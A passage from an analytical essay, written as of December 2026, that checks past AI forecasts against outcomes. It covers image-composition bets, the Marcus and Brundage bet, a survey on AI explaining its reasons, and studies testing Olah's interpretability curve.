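where $p$ is the probability given and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. The Metaculus forecast scores 0.81, much worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. Alexander reports that prediction markets gave 62%, which scores 0.38. One question can't show whether these forecasters are usually overconfident, but they clearly were here.

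Even with fixed terms, people disagreed about whether the pictures met them. The September 2022 claim failed because staff at Surge AI, a data-labeling company, thought the bell on the llama's tail was unclear and the basketball was too orange. *Checking in on Scott’s composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Imagen 3 four passes, while Alexander gave it three.

The terms were also lenient because they allowed ten attempts per prompt (pass@10). A model that gets any given picture right only 10% of the time has a $1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%$ chance of passing a prompt and about a 77% chance of passing at least three of five, so it would probably have won. GPT-4o produced all five pictures on the first try, but the bet did not test reliability.

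In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that image models had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had found a prompt that GPT-4o also failed, in which a fox wearing lipstick reads a newspaper while a raven with a key in its mouth sits on the fox's shoulder.

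The two men read the same kind of failure differently. Alexander thinks models match ever deeper patterns and that the remaining gap is one of degree, while Marcus thinks the failures come from limits inherent in language models. One failed picture can't distinguish these views. Suppose a model gets each detail right with probability $q$, independently of the others. It then gets all $d$ details right with probability $q^d$, and succeeds half the time when

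$$d=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln q}.$$

That is about 3 details if $q=0.8$, 14 if $q=0.95$ and 69 if $q=0.99$. If Alexander is right, this number should keep rising on unpublished prompts. If Marcus is right, it should level off, or unusual combinations such as five-legged dogs should keep failing even in short prompts. Marcus predicted that counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, but didn't say how many minutes of searching would count as easy.

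### The Marcus and Brundage bet

Marcus agreed to more precise terms in a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. On December 30, 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks, here in shortened form:

1. Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Answer questions about new novels reliably, including things the text only implies.
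3. Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious hallucinations.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain description, without just joining existing libraries together.
7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
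8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays on the same condition.
9. Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries on the same condition.
10. Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. A panel acceptable to both will judge whether each task was feasible at modest cost, such as $1 million of computation and ten person-weeks of work. The bet allows some tailoring to a task, but not ten completely separate systems.

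At those stakes Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning is 20/22, or about 91%. The tasks are neither independent nor equally hard, but if they were both, he would need about an 89% chance of success on each to reach that. Marcus and Brundage described four of the tasks, apparently the last four, as testing the limits of the most proficient humans, so a system that did the other six would still need two of those. In early 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. The same page listed a 90% chance that AI would meet the mathematical challenge before 2030. Many forecasters therefore probably doubted the deadline and the number of tasks required more than the direction of progress.

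With a year to go, the evidence is strongest for the tasks that a program can check. Anthropic's agents translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, which is relevant to the tenth task, but the agreed test is 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas, within the cost limit. Even a perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate of about 14%. Astra's results on unfamiliar puzzle games are relevant to the fourth task, though "almost any new video game" covers far more than small turn-based ones. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis might count toward the ninth, if the judges consider it comparable to a Nobel-caliber discovery. The tasks involving films, obituaries and screenplays need human judgment, and nobody has tested them under the bet's terms.

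The bet doesn't restrict architecture, so a hybrid that did eight tasks would win for Brundage, even if it worked exactly as Marcus had recommended. A win for Brundage would show that AI had become much more general, but not that neural networks could do the tasks without explicit structure. It would also be some evidence of trustworthiness, because several of the tasks include words like "reliably" and "bug-free", but only the mathematical task has a set number of successes in a row.

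### What researchers expected users to know by 2028

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, asked whether users of typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. "True reasons" meant that the AI correctly explains its internal decision-making in a way people can understand, whether or not the decision is right. Of 912 respondents, 20% thought this more likely than not. The median answer was "unlikely", which meant a probability of 10% to 40%.

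The median respondent gave an even chance that at least some leading systems in 2043 would be trustworthy in explaining their actions. This seems to reflect cautious optimism about the extra fifteen years, though part of the difference could come from the wording, since "at least some" systems is an easier standard than "typical" ones. By contrast, 81% thought it likely or very likely that some systems in 2043 would be able to talk like a human expert on most topics. These researchers evidently expected systems to converse fluently before they could explain themselves dependably, which fairly describes the systems of 2026.

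Only 15% of the people contacted for the survey took part, and Grace and colleagues noted that small changes in wording produced large changes in some answers. The 2028 question also lacks a way to measure the outcome. One possible test would be to change a factor that affects a model's answer and count how often its explanation mentions that factor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% in 2025 on a similar test that used hints as the factors. If a typical model scored 95% in 2028, on factors its developer did not know about in advance, the pessimistic majority would look wrong. The decline in readable reasoning during 2026 makes such a score less likely.

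### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI, suspected that networks get harder to read, then easier, then harder again as they improve. Most people who discussed transparency assumed that they only get harder. Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), described Olah's curve in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. On this curve, very simple models are readable. Somewhat stronger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity for the right concepts and use muddled ones instead. As networks approach human ability, their concepts become crisp and familiar. Beyond that point, the concepts stay crisp but become alien to people.

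Olah's evidence was that InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, seemed more readable than the older, weaker AlexNet. He later played down the curve in a comment on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*. He wrote that he had made it for a talk in about 2017 as "a vague intuition", and he listed other possible causes for the pattern, including quirks of the image networks he had studied.

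*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested the middle of the curve with human participants. The study used 767 units from nine image networks, where a unit is roughly one detector inside the network. For each unit, participants saw nine pictures that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then guessed which of two new pictures would activate it more. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

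With real photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Neither more parameters nor 400 times as much training data helped, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest. The 80% figure overstates how well people understood the units, because the new pictures were the most extreme ones available. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers used slightly less extreme pictures.

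Nine networks is a small sample, though the researchers thought that more would be unlikely to change the picture drastically. A year later, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with software that measures how similar two pictures look. Let $\Delta(q)$ be how much more a picture $q$ resembles the strongly activating examples than the weakly activating ones. The software picks the right picture with probability

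$$p=\sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-)]\big),$$

where $q^+$ is the picture that activates the unit more, $q^-$ is the other one, $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability, and the researchers set $\alpha$ using a few of the human results. The score for a unit is the average of $p$ over 20 such choices. These scores closely matched the human ones and correctly predicted which untested units people would find easy or hard.

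The software made it possible to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. More accurate networks tended to be less readable, with a correlation of about −0.5. The most readable network was GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). Olah had seen readability improve up to that network.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, then scored how well each explanation predicted when the neuron would activate. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had an explanation that scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI reported that the method worked poorly on larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain. A high score also did not guarantee a reliable explanation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Jing Huang and colleagues,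 found that even the most confident explanations had high error rates and gave little information about what the neurons caused the model to do.

These results count against the rising part of the curve, but they all concern single units or neurons. If a large network spreads each concept over many neurons, its concepts could be clear even if its individual neurons are hard to interpret. *Scaling Monosemanticity* supports this for Claude 3 Sonnet, where randomly sampled sparse autoencoder features were significantly easier to interpret than randomly sampled neurons. However, the study compared features with neurons within one model, so it doesn't test whether larger models have clearer features than smaller ones. In a preliminary study of image networks, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found no systematic advantage for such features.

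The most favorable evidence for a rising curve comes from networks trained to be readable. Madsen and colleagues measured four properties of their concept networks, and all four improved with more computation. The networks detected the right concepts more often, kept labeled and unlabeled concepts more separate, relied less on the unexplained remainder, and promoted words that fit each concept's label better. Training directly rewarded only the first three, which makes the fourth more interesting. However, the fixed list of concepts was too long for the smallest networks to handle, which may exaggerate the improvement, and none of the four measures shows whether a person can follow how the network arrived at a concept.

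Hubinger added that the final drop in the curve might disappear if a machine did the interpreting, which no longer seems far-fetched. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) describes a study in which GPT-6 Astra could interpret and modify a network's raw weights from a text listing of the numbers. Such a listing is practical only for small networks, and people would have to trust the interpretation of a model they can't themselves interpret.

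### Verdicts on eleven claims

Two more forecasts belong in the table below. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) predicted that within 20 years people would see "unbiased, transparent AI systems performing high-stakes tasks that humans can trust", if research received proper support, a condition that would excuse almost any failure. By contrast, Marcus's *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* quoted Elon Musk's 2024 guess that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against it, and an investor proposed raising the stake to $10 million.

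Advocates of scale also expected models to become reliable as they grew. In Surge AI's summary, Alexander hypothesized that more data and computation would largely fix the errors models made in 2022, with "bigger (but not fundamentally different) models".

| Claim | Type | Test | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin, 2018: simple models often match complex ones on well-prepared tables | Cost | Benchmarks on tables | Mostly true for noisy yes-or-no predictions, but weaker since pretrained models |
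| Sutton, 2019: methods that exploit computation overtake built-in knowledge | Capability | SCAN, Olympiad problems, dialogue | Mostly true, often with general tools attached |
| US roadmap, 2019: transparent, trusted high-stakes AI within 20 years | Trust | None named | Not due until 2039 |
| Olah, 2019: networks become more readable as they near human ability | Cost | 835 image networks | False for single units, undecided for features |
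| Marcus, 2020: systems without detailed world models "will forever resemble GPT-2" | Capability | Unfamiliar games | False if people must build the models in |
| Alexander, 2022: image models' mix-ups will go within months | Capability | Five prompts | False, though he won the three-year bet |
| Vitor, 2022: no image model will pass three prompts by June 2025 | Capability | Five prompts | False |
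| Alexander, 2022: bigger models will largely fix current errors | Capability and trust | New tasks, repeated | True of many specific errors, undecided for open-ended reliability |
| OpenAI, 2023: smarter models will give better explanations of networks | Trust | Explanation scores | True of the scores, undecided for catching serious errors |
| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025 | Capability | None named | False on a plain reading |
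| Guide Labs, 2025: readability is a "fixed tax" | Cost | Loss curves of small networks | Undecided |

Most of the capability claims have clearly proved right or wrong, with errors in both directions, but none of the trust claims has. Researchers have run thousands of tests of what models can do, and very few of whether people catch more mistakes when a system is readable.

### Recurring errors

The most common mistake was to treat the failures of one model as limits of all models of its kind. Marcus did this with GPT-2 and Vitor with DALL-E 2. Their examples were real failures, but testing one model at one size can't reveal a trend. Kaplan and colleagues could forecast loss because they had trained many networks of different sizes. A critic could look for a trend in failures by running the same questions on several generations of models and checking whether the error rate falls. An error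 rate that stayed constant across generations would be much better evidence of a limit.

Optimists made the same mistake with successes. Alexander declared victory after three months because of a few promising pictures, and Olah based his curve on a network that turned out to be unusual.

Forecasters also shifted between claims about capability, trust and cost. Alexander's essay opened by saying he had bet on AI mastering compositionality, but his terms required only one good picture in ten on three prompts. Marcus was right to object, but he had written in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?* that compositionality was what he mainly meant when he said AI had hit a wall. "Hitting a wall" suggests that progress will stop. If the only evidence for the wall is that somebody can still find a failing prompt, it has become a claim about reliability, which steady progress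 can't refute. Advocates of scale make the reverse shift, from capability to trust, when they present a higher average score as a reason to trust a system.

A third error was to apply results about tables to language. Rudin's argument works for a table because the columns already have meanings and noise limits what extra complexity can gain. Scaling laws describe nearly the opposite situation, in which a language model's loss keeps falling as the network grows. The accuracy of three-rule models for predicting rearrest is therefore almost no evidence about language. Scaling laws don't prove that a readable language model must be worse, though, since a large network might also be readable.

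Inferring from results on images and speech to small tabular datasets also fails. DARPA's chart put all of machine learning on one line from accurate to explainable, and the success of deep networks with images and speech made the line look plausible. A court would be making this mistake if it bought a black-box model for a small tabular dataset because deep learning had performed best at image recognition.

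### Whether the contest was fair

Advocates of readable models can object that nobody gave their designs a proper chance. No leading laboratory has announced a readable architecture trained at the scale of its best models. Steerling-8B, with 8 billion parameters, came from a small company, and OpenAI's sparse transformers were tiny research models. Dense networks received most of the money and years of tuning. If engineers halve the computation a design needs every year, it needs 1/256 as much after eight years. A rival that missed those improvements would look far less efficient even if it were just as good in principle.

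Hardware adds to the imbalance. Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Deep networks benefited from graphics chips. Weight-sparse transformers fit those chips poorly, which is the main reason they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones. If a new chip removed a factor of 50, the multiplier would fall to between 2 and 20, which is still high but might be acceptable for a medical or military system.

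The objection is strong for that design and much weaker elsewhere. Concept layers use ordinary dense multiplication, so they benefit from most improvements to transformers. Rule lists and additive models run on a laptop, so expensive chips don't explain why they lost to pretrained models, although those models did use far more computation. In dialogue, hand-built systems started with the advantage. Amazon and Apple had large teams and millions of users, and had put years of work into their old assistants, yet both rebuilt them around language models. Hybrids also had rich sponsors, including Google DeepMind, and the more specialized ones soon lost their lead to general models.

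Advocates of scale could also reply that their forecast included chips and money. Sutton argued that computation would get cheaper and that methods able to use it would win. A forecast of what companies will build should take into account the hardware they are likely to have. Rudin's claim that readability need not reduce performance is about what is possible, so it should not depend on that hardware.

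The imbalance does little to defend the strong capability claim, which said that opaque networks would stall. They didn't, and more money for their rivals would not have changed that. It also does little to excuse the lack of evidence on trust, because an experiment in which radiologists or loan officers look for errors costs far less than training a large model. It matters most for estimates of the penalty for making language models readable. The high estimates come from small networks on unsuitable chips, and the low ones come from a design that leaves most of the network opaque. Nobody knows how large the penalty would be for a strictly readable language model after the years of engineering that dense networks have had, or whether people could still read a large one.
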